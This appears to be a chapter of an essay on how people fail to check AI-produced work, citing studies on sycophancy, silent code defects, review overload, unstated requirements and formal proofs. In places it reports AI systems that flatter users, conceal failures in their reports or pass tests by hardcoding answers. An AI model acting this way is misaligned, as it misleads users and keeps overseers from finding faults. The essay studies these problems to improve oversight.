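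OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

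In this case, users gave a thumbs-up to answers that did not serve them well, and OpenAI approved a model that did not behave as the company wanted, partly because it took those users' approval as evidence. OpenAI had people with the expertise to sense the problem, but it gave more weight to the numbers.

It is less clear how much of the users' approval came from their inability to judge the answers. One person who asks whether her business plan is sound may be unable to tell deserved praise from flattery, while another may recognise the flattery and enjoy it anyway. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these happened. The update is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can move a system away from what its developer wants, but weaker evidence that this happens because users can't judge the answers.

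Approval can also depend on when someone gives it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them after several days. A developer who collects ratings straight after each answer will miss this, even if every user eventually notices it.

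OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided within two days that the behaviour was wrong, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It probably noticed so quickly because users and staff could read the flattery in the model's replies. If the same thumbs-up ratings had taught a model to write code that ran smoothly but was less secure, users would have seen much less to complain about.

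## Being unable to check and failing to check

In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), two software developers described using AI-written code that they had not properly checked. The first had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could confirm how the program behaved, but could not assess its code. The second sometimes submitted AI-written code without reviewing it adequately. More careful reading might have been enough for the second developer, but the first would have had to learn the technology before assessing the code.

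The objection to narrow targets is about people who are unable to check the work, but much of the evidence that people approve bad work comes from people who were able to check it and failed to.

### Four reasons for approving bad work

A person may approve bad work because she lacks the skill, time, or attention to judge it, or because she lacks access to what she would have to inspect. Only a lack of skill, such as the shop owner's with her database, is a competence gap.

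The evaluators in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues mostly lacked time. Attention can fail even when people have plenty of skill and time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent asks its user for permission so often that she stops paying close attention to what she is permitting. Outside specialists cannot check OpenAI's unreleased physics proof, however skilled they are, because they have no access to it. Users of AI agents can have a milder form of this problem because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents may edit or delete files silently and may give reports that conceal failures.

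A person who misses a fault has a competence gap, and so was unable to check the work, if she would still miss it given more time, a good reason to look hard and everything she would need to inspect, but no further teaching. If she would find the fault under those conditions, she only failed to check.

This matters because premises 2 to 4 of the objection all concern competence. If people approve bad work mainly because they are rushed or distracted, then when they take the time to check, they can still tell whether an AI system did what they wanted, and narrow targets keep their advantage. A lack of competence is harder to deal with, because extra time does little for someone who does not know what to look for.

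In practice, the reasons work goes unchecked overlap. A skilled reviewer needs less time, and someone who has never heard of access rules will not think to check them, so her ignorance can look like carelessness.

### An experiment with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) investigates where checking goes wrong. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. For each person, two of the agent's programs were correct, and two failed visibly and included a comment pointing to the problem. The other two each had a *silent defect*, a fault that causes no visible failure and passes the checks provided.

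Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each program had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. After three tasks, one of each kind, participants saw how their programs had done, and then they did three more.

One program was meant to calculate what each club member owed, accounting for charges, refunds and cancellations. The planted defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. But if a participant entered a charge of 20 and a refund of 20, the program would report a debt of 20 instead of zero.

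Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. They fixed 27.8% in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

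The researchers also reconstructed what participants had done before handing over each program. The 43 unfixed defects divide up as follows.

| How far the checking got | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the program | 5 |
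| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Most participants did check, but in 29 of these cases they never tested a specific requirement. One participant said in an interview that they had mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. That looks diligent in a session log, but it leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong with its own work.

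### How much of this was lack of skill

Participants who rated their Python skills more highly fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. We would expect this if competence matters, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, compared with 23 intermediate ones. Each beginner had two silent defects to fix, and together they fixed 2 out of 12, so two more successes would have doubled their rate. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so a group of six could do badly because it was given the hard ones. The overall correlation between skill and success was moderate (0.34) and only just statistically significant.

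There is better evidence that effort and attention mattered. Participants recognised 30.6% of the defects in the first round and 54.3% in the second, although they can hardly have learned much Python in a single session. They went beyond the required checks about 91% of the time in both rounds. One participant said that a failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Many of the first-round misses were therefore probably failures to check.

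This evidence has limits too. Participants may have learned what sort of fault the researchers tended to plant, which would not be very useful outside the laboratory. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that went without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. And after the shop owner has had three databases built, usually no one will tell her which ones were insecure.

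The difference in time is also less impressive than it looks, because the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the fault. Some defects stayed hidden even when people worked for longer. One program was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged back-to-back classes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on it and only one in 12 fixed the defect, compared with 6.1 minutes and nine in 12 for the billing program.

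Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found even less sign that skill helps. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Programmers took longer when they caught a wrong assertion (123 seconds on average) than when they accepted it (97 seconds). Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who judged accurately.

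Skill could still matter a great deal across a wider range of people and programs. Everyone in both experiments could read Python, and the programs were short. The shop owner, who cannot read code, would not have qualified for either. The results therefore mostly show how people with some competence fail to use it, and provide little evidence about premise 4, which concerns people without it.

The billing defect is an exception, because finding it took only a careful reading of the requirements and the idea of trying a refund. A bookkeeper who had never programmed could have done that, perhaps better than some of the programmers.

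### Why people stop looking

People tend to monitor an automated system less closely once it has worked well for a while, which researchers call *automation complacency*. This may have happened quickly in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one correct program in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be a fluke, but a loss of skill can't plausibly explain a change within a few minutes.

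Complacency can be reasonable when checking would take more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds half of all faults, and each fault found saves an hour of trouble later. If half of the programs are faulty, a check saves 15 minutes of trouble on average, so it is worth doing. If only one program in ten is faulty, it saves just three minutes, so it is not. Regular AI users whom Dissanayake's team interviewed before the experiment reasoned in much the same way, checking less when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before.

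Users estimate the share of faulty work from the faults they have noticed, but nobody notices a silent defect at the time. After 20 insecure databases that all seemed to work, a user would conclude that her AI system is very reliable and check the next one less. She may also forget that checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If a leak could ruin her business, ten minutes of effective checking would be worth it even if only one database in a hundred were faulty.

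### More code than reviewers can read

An organisation can have the expertise to check AI work but not enough time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

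The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

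Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of this increase, and the study's main estimate of its effect is a more cautious factor of 1.46. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

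The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before, but still commented on about three a month. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The obvious indicators of code quality hardly changed. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they do not claim that review still worked.

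The merge rate is not very informative, because a company that approves changes more leniently will keep merging them. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but someone has to notice a fault before the company can revert the change. In an invented example, developers submit 100 changes a month, of which 10 are faulty. Reviewers stop six of the faulty changes, and the company merges the other 94 changes. People later notice faults in two of the remaining four and revert them, so the revert rate of 2.1% leaves out the two faulty changes nobody noticed.

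A year later, developers submit 300 changes, of which 30 are faulty. The reviewers are busier and stop only 12 of the faulty ones, so the company merges 288 changes, 18 of them faulty. Everyone who might notice these faults is busier too, and they find only a third. They revert six of the 288 changes, so the revert rate is again 2.1%, but the number of undetected faults has risen from two a month to 12.

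Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures would detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

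The flat revert rate fits less worrying explanations equally well. The AI reviewers may have been good, or the human reviewers may never have caught much, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

The reviewers in this case were professional engineers reading their own company's code, so lack of expertise was not their main difficulty. The company could have restored human review by merging fewer changes or giving engineers more time to review them. That would have required no new knowledge, but it would have sacrificed some of the speed the company wanted from AI. Principals may face this choice even in fields they know well, and may face it more often as AI systems become faster and cheaper.

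### Whether delegating work erodes the skill of judging it

People who fail to check AI work could also become unable to check it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them.

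Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence that experts can lose a skill in this way. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. This is worrying because spotting a growth unaided is very close to the skill a doctor needs to notice that the AI has missed one.

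The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the only direct evidence the review found of doctors losing skill after using AI. The study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been doing worse for some other reason.

The evidence is firmer that beginners can fail to acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors, all of which they would need to judge AI-written code. According to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, the AI group scored 50% on average and the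 other group 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seems to have greatly affected their scores. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where participants stayed mentally involved, for instance by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked a simulated AI assistant for help did worse once it was gone, particularly if they had done less independent reasoning.

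Other evidence suggests that the loss is neither universal nor rapid. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* surveyed practitioners, and 64.2% of respondents listed skill degradation among the problems of AI, but the same percentage reported significant learning benefits from it and another 32.1% reported some. In the experiment with planted faults, people with more experience of AI agents fixed about as many silent defects as people with less. If delegation quickly ruined people's judgement, the more experienced group should have done worse, although the sample was small and good programmers may use agents more.

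People who hand their work to AI while learning a skill are reasonably likely to be worse at judging such work later, at least if they don't try to understand what they get back. It is plausible, but much less certain, that experts lose a skill they already have. Employers may find it hard to see either happening. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Its results suggest that a test without AI can help tell them apart.

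## Wishes that a person lacks the knowledge to state

A person checks a piece of work by comparing it with what she wanted, so she needs to have wanted something fairly definite. When the shop owner asked for a customer database, she mentioned addresses, past orders and a login page. She did not mention backups, because it had not occurred to her that the records could be lost, and she did not say whether employees should lose access on the day they leave. The AI system has to do something about both. If she approves the result, it is still unclear what she wanted on either point, if anything.

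### Four gaps in a request

Someone who orders work outside her field may know what result she wants but not how to get it. A shop owner, for example, may want customers to stop receiving the same newsletter twice without knowing that this involves finding duplicate records. This gap is mostly harmless, because she can describe the result in her own words and will hear from customers if the problem continues.

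Other aims have conditions that she leaves unstated. When she asks for a login page, she assumes it will keep strangers out. She would agree at once that an open database is not what she asked for, but she could not list what keeping strangers out requires.

She may also have no preference between options until she has tried them. For example, the AI system might ask whether her customer list should open sorted by name or by latest purchase.

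Finally, she may never have thought of some possibilities. For example, the database could show her which regular customers have stopped coming, so that she could write to them. She never wished for this, so a database without it can still fulfil her wish, and she would be right to approve it. But she is worse off than if someone had mentioned the idea, and checking whether her satisfaction matches the fulfilment of her wish will not reveal the loss.

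In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates responds by asking an uneducated slave boy to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first doubles the sides to four feet, which gives 16 square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. With Socrates' help, he finds the answer, a square built on the diagonal of the original.

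Socrates concludes that the boy's soul was recalling something it already knew. A simpler explanation is that the boy understood the question. He could count square feet, so he could recognise a wrong answer without knowing how to find the right one. The shop owner is in the same position with her newsletters. Meno's puzzle is harder to solve when she asks for security, because she has no comparable way to check the result.

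### Two readings of "a secure database"

If she adds the word "secure" to her request, she might mean whatever security requires, including measures she has never heard of. Or she might mean only the features she has in mind, such as a login page. The same work can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

| What she receives | If she wants whatever security requires | If she wants the features she has in mind |
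|---|---|---|
| A password page, with records that strangers can read by another route | Her wish was not met | Her wish was met |
| Well-protected records that she opens with her fingerprint, without a password | Her wish was met | Her wish was not met |

If she wants only the features she has in mind, she can check the work herself, which is the advantage of a narrow target. But an AI system could then give her the open database and still count as having done what she wanted. If she also wants whatever security requires, the target is much more useful to her, but she cannot tell whether the system has met it.

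The shop owner's reaction to a leak would be some evidence of what she meant. "This isn't what I asked for" would suggest that she wanted real security, while "I asked for the wrong thing" would suggest that she wanted the features. With a word like "secure", most people would probably have the first reaction. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how people can mean more than they know. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm" because he relied on other people who could. The shop owner relies on security engineers in the same way.

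Sales law in the United Kingdom has a similar rule for goods. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, if a buyer tells a business what she needs the goods for, the goods must be reasonably fit for that purpose, unless she did not rely on the seller's skill or it was unreasonable for her to rely on it. She does not have to list the properties that would make them fit.

However, experts cannot settle everything about the shop owner's wish. No database is safe from every attacker, and how much protection is enough depends on how much a leak would harm her and how much inconvenience she will accept. An engineer can tell her that logging staff out after five minutes makes the records safer, but only she knows how annoying this would be with a queue at the till.

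### How often AI systems meet unstated conditions

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* presents SusVibes, a benchmark that tests how AI agents handle one unstated condition, that the code be secure. The researchers collected 186 features of open-source programs that human programmers had built insecurely and someone had later repaired. They removed each feature and had an AI agent write a request that described what the feature should do but left out the security risk. They gave the requests to coding agents and tested whether the new code worked and whether it avoided the old weakness.

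The agent that most often wrote working code did so for 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them. In one task, an agent wrote a password check whose response time varied, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames existed. An ordinary user would never notice the difference.

Stating the wish more fully helped only a little. All the agents had received a general reminder to consider security. Also naming the type of weakness to avoid raised the share of code that both worked and was secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%. A shop owner who knew exactly what to ask for would therefore still often have received insecure code. In these tests, the agents' limited ability or thoroughness seems to have mattered more than what the request left out.

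Newer agents do much better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes. It tells agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that a vulnerability exists. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives results from February 2026 for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its code worked in 45.3% of tasks and was both functional and secure in 6.1%. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 87.2% and 37.4% for the same tool with Claude Fable 5.1. The secure share of working code thus rose from about 13% to 43%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports similar results for OpenAI's newest model, at 82.1% and 34.1%.

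Endor Labs sells security products, and its scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper. The tasks are also harder than average, because a human programmer once got each of them wrong. The finding that 57% of working code from the best agents is insecure therefore cannot be generalized to all coding tasks. But these agents still miss an unstated condition in many cases where it is easy to miss.

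Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and left some out of each set of instructions. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

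Conditional requirements apply only in particular situations, and the user may not know she is in one. Someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China may not ask about visas because she does not know she needs one. Stronger models guessed more of the requirements in the experiment, and the models tested are now old, so current models would probably guess a higher percentage.

A model's guesses can also change without warning. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in performance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models followed instructions less reliably as the list of requirements grew.

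### Standards that form while people look

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often build their preferences when asked for them. Part of his evidence comes from pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had been reporting a preference they already held, they should have ranked the bets in the same order both times.

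Comparison can also change what people care about. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the new-looking dictionary offered more than people who saw only the torn one, but people who saw both offered more for the torn one. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but 10,000 entries means little to someone who does not know how many a music dictionary usually has. A user who sees a single database may likewise give a lot of weight to how it looks.

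People who grade AI work show a similar effect. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine professionals who build products with language models to assess a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

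These participants were professionals and the task was simple, so people's standards can shift even without a large competence gap. The study was small, but its main finding is about people, so it has not dated as quickly as results about 2024 models.

It is less clear how such a shift bears on whether the work met the wish. A participant who adds a criterion may have discovered something she wanted all along. One who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that her rule was too strict, or may have lowered her standard to fit what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also questions whether such changes are genuine. One rough test is whether the participant would keep the relaxed rule after seeing an output that met the strict one.

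Looking at more examples helps only with qualities that a person can see. In the same study, lay users' criteria emphasized clarity, format and tone more, and technical correctness less. A shop owner who tries ten databases may form firm views about search boxes but learn nothing about access rules.

Many users seem to know what they want. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that the most common type of user kept a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's work. This type was the most common even in vibe coding sessions, at 36.7%. Users changed their goals in only 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of others. Vibe coders may have firmer wishes, or they may see less of the work and so have fewer reasons to change their minds.

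### Possibilities nobody mentions

Economists distinguish being uncertain about something from being unaware of it. If the shop owner is uncertain about floods, she gives them some probability and can ask whether her insurance covers them, but if she is unaware of them, she gives them no probability at all and does not know to ask.

Emel Filiz-Ozbay applies this distinction to insurance in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012). In her model, the insurer can foresee events that the customer cannot, and can make the customer aware of them by mentioning them in the contract. Sometimes the insurer does better by not mentioning an event, because the customer then thinks the policy covers everything that could happen, and the insurer owes nothing for losses she did not foresee. Competition can help, because a rival insurer may win her business by mentioning what the first one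 left out.

Training on approval could give an AI system a reason not to raise needs that the user didn't know to mention. A user who hears about backups, access rules and data protection law might rate the system lower than one who just receives a finished page. This is speculative, and a user might equally rate a system higher for warning her of a problem.

If the system showed her a list of everything it plans to build and asked her to approve it, she would find a missing item harder to spot than a wrong one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this difference in language models. In one test, models judged whether single words met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and also had to pick out every word in a short list that met it. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, they scored 0.60 to 0.77 at judging words, depending on the model's size,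 but only 0.26 to 0.48 at listing them.

Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review the lists. The models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing entry, a reviewer has to think of it herself instead of questioning what is already on the list.

The reviewers were models, so the ratio may be different for people. The models also wrote their lists without reasoning first. When a stronger model could reason first about a task with a simple rule, the difference between judging and listing almost disappeared. But no simple rule generates everything that a small shop needs from its database. If the shop owner reviews the system's plan, she will probably find it easier to cross out a newsletter she does not want than to notice that the plan leaves out backups.

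### Asking the user

An obvious remedy is for the AI system to ask questions before it starts. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tested this on reports of software problems. When they had a language model remove some of the details, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. In a related experiment, they trained a small model to ask questions before the agent started work. The agent then solved 36.8% of the problems, 88% as many as it solved with complete reports. The small model asked three questions on average, and GPT-5 needed about five for the same result.

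The researchers trained their model to prefer questions that users can answer. By this standard, "What URL appears in the error message?" is a good question, and a question about the internal state of the "cache manager", a part of the program that most users never see, is a bad one. This saves users' time, but a question can be important even if the user can't answer it. The shop owner could not say which access rules her database needs, and a system that avoids asking about them still has to choose some.

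The experiment also assumes a well-informed user, because GPT-5 played the user and had the complete report. *SWE-Clar* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, because an AI "client" answers from a full set of requirements and another AI system checks the answers for accuracy before the coding agent receives them. *ClarEval* (2026) imitates non-technical users by replacing technical terms with everyday ones, such as "prime number" with "special number", but the simulated user still knows the concept. These benchmarks therefore test how well systems draw out what a client already knows, and give little evidence about clients who do not know the answers.

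It is better to ask such clients about consequences. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates programs under different answers to a question and checks whether they behave differently. The question is worth asking only if they do, and the system could then describe the difference in ordinary language. Instead of asking the shop owner about access rules, it could ask a question the owner can answer better than any engineer: "Should your weekend staff be able to see customers' home addresses?"

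The system still has to identify what to ask. *CONTRA* describes an earlier method that generated several programs and asked about differences in their behavior. If every program left the records open to strangers, the method would find no difference and would not ask about access.

Users may not realise that they need help. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) argue that professionals can drift into neighbouring fields that look familiar but that they cannot judge. They propose giving the AI system a profile of what the user knows, so that it offers more warnings and explanations in other fields. In a pilot, they gave four models the same 30 computing questions with two user profiles. The models intervened on one question when the profile listed computing as a strength and on all 30 when it listed literature. This shows that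 the models followed the profile, but no human users took part, so it does not show that the extra warnings helped anyone.

### Defaults from professional practice

Some questions have an answer that suits nearly everyone, so asking them would be tiresome. An electrician does not ask a customer whether she wants her sockets earthed. An AI system could likewise follow professional standards by default, and assume that a database with personal information needs restricted access and regular backups unless the user says otherwise. A shop owner would get these protections without having heard of them, and an auditor would have a clear standard to check the work against.

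The Endor Labs results show that a general instruction to follow good practice is not enough. Written standards also leave out some of what a good professional knows. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that organisations write down only 5% to 20% of their knowledge. This seems hard to measure precisely, but an experienced engineer certainly notices things that no checklist mentions.

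Standards also suit typical clients better than unusual ones. Keeping a customer's full order history may be a sensible default for a shop that sells scarves. But if a shop sells wigs to people having chemotherapy, its customers may want it to delete those records quickly. The owner knows this, but she may not know that the system has chosen to keep the records. So the system should tell her about defaults whose merits depend on facts that only she knows.

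### What she would want if she knew more

The most general remedy is to serve the wish that a person would have if she were better informed. The philosopher Peter Railton gives an example in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell, wants a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want clear fluids instead. Similarly, if the shop owner knew how databases work, she would ask for restricted access and backups.

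This remedy covers unstated conditions and possibilities the shop owner has never considered, but it is not obvious where it should stop. She might not want a database at all if she knew more about retail, and she might want to sell the shop if she knew what it was like to live without one to run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. That target is far more ambitious than helping the shop owner, but the system moves towards it each time it takes account of more information that she lacks.

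A good reply to this worry is that informing someone about databases corrects her beliefs without idealising her values. When she learns that strangers can read her records, her belief about the database changes, but she cares about her customers' privacy as much as before. The system only has to detect that her request rested on a mistake about how to get something she already wants, and it needs no theory of what she would value after years of reflection.

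This reply is convincing for backups and access rules, but some information does more than correct a person's beliefs about how to get what they want. If the shop owner learns that her database could track which regular customers have stopped coming, she might be delighted or feel uneasy about watching people so closely. She may never have thought about this, so the system cannot simply look up her existing values.

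What she wants can also depend on how the system informs her. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1% each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Both figures are accurate, but she might pay for better protection if she hears the second and not if she hears the first. If she forms her preference on the spot, as Slovic suggests people often do, there may be no single answer to what she would want if informed until someone chooses how to inform her.

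The system can explain the choice to her and let her decide, or it can guess what she would decide if she understood it. Explaining takes some of her time, but she then has a wish that she can state. Guessing saves her the time but gives her something else that she cannot check. A developer could test such guesses by explaining the choice to a sample of users and comparing their decisions with the system's predictions. This should work well for backups, which take a minute to explain, but less well for choices that users could understand only after a course in computer security.

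## Tests and formal proofs as checks that need less expertise

In the experiment with planted faults, a bookkeeper who cannot program could have caught the billing defect by trying a refund. She would have needed to understand only what a refund does.

In a mechanical check, someone generally writes a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the work must do, and a machine compares the work with it. The principal then has to understand the specification instead of the work, which helps her a great deal if the specification is much simpler than the work and covers what she wants.

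### What a passed test shows

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The shop owner could describe tests for her database in plain sentences, and a programmer or an AI system could turn them into code.

| What she wants | A test for it | A fault that the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| She can find any customer | Add a customer called Okafor and search for "Okafor" | The search fails for names with accents |
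| Strangers cannot read the records | Open a customer's page without logging in and expect a refusal | The database also answers requests that bypass the website |
| Former employees lose access | Delete an employee's account and try the old password | A phone that is already logged in stays logged in |

She can understand all three tests without reading any code. But each covers one case, and she would need some expertise to think of the faults in the last column.

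Many tests together can support a broader conclusion if they resemble the inputs the program will handle in use. Suppose a program for the shop's till gets one order in 100 wrong. If the owner tests it on 100 orders picked at random from a very large number of past ones, the chance that all 100 come out right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 orders, the chance falls to about 5%.

This reasoning fails for security, because attackers do not pick their requests at random. The Czech voucher shop could have passed a test on every order an honest customer had ever placed. On the Endor Labs benchmark, too, more than half of the best agents' working code failed the security tests.

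Tests of a program's results also don't check how it is written. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing tests, it began to write less readable code, which is harder to repair or extend.

It also matters who writes the tests. If an AI system misreads the rule about refunds, it may write a program and a test that share the mistake, and the test will pass. A program can also pass by containing the expected answers, for instance by printing zero for exactly the charge and refund that the test uses. So it makes sense to keep some tests hidden from the system that writes the program.

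### What Lean checks

A proof can show that the sum of any two even numbers is even, which trying examples cannot do because there are infinitely many pairs. An even number is twice some whole number, so if the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number.

Mathematicians can write such arguments in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express. In Lean, a statement corresponds to a data type, and a proof to a program that produces data of that type. In the even-number example, the program takes m and n and returns m + n, with the steps showing that this is half of the sum. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

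This check works the same way no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone can follow it, which makes formal proof the strongest answer to the competence gap. The check is bounded, so any proof that passes is correct, apart from two risks. The kernel could have a bug, as the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan warned in The Indian Express. Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add their own assumptions, so a checker has to confirm that the finished proof contains neither.

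Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, but referees failed for years to certify his argument. He then turned to a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof.

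That proof is 13 million lines long, but the theorem can be stated in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who remembers powers from school can understand what a computer has confirmed, even though very few people could follow the proof.

### Proofs with and without a certificate

Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument. In February 2026, the mathematicians behind First Proof published the first ten problems of their test. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the AI systems the mathematicians tried produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Most of the outside submissions seemed to be "very convincing nonsense", and experts needed days to examine them.

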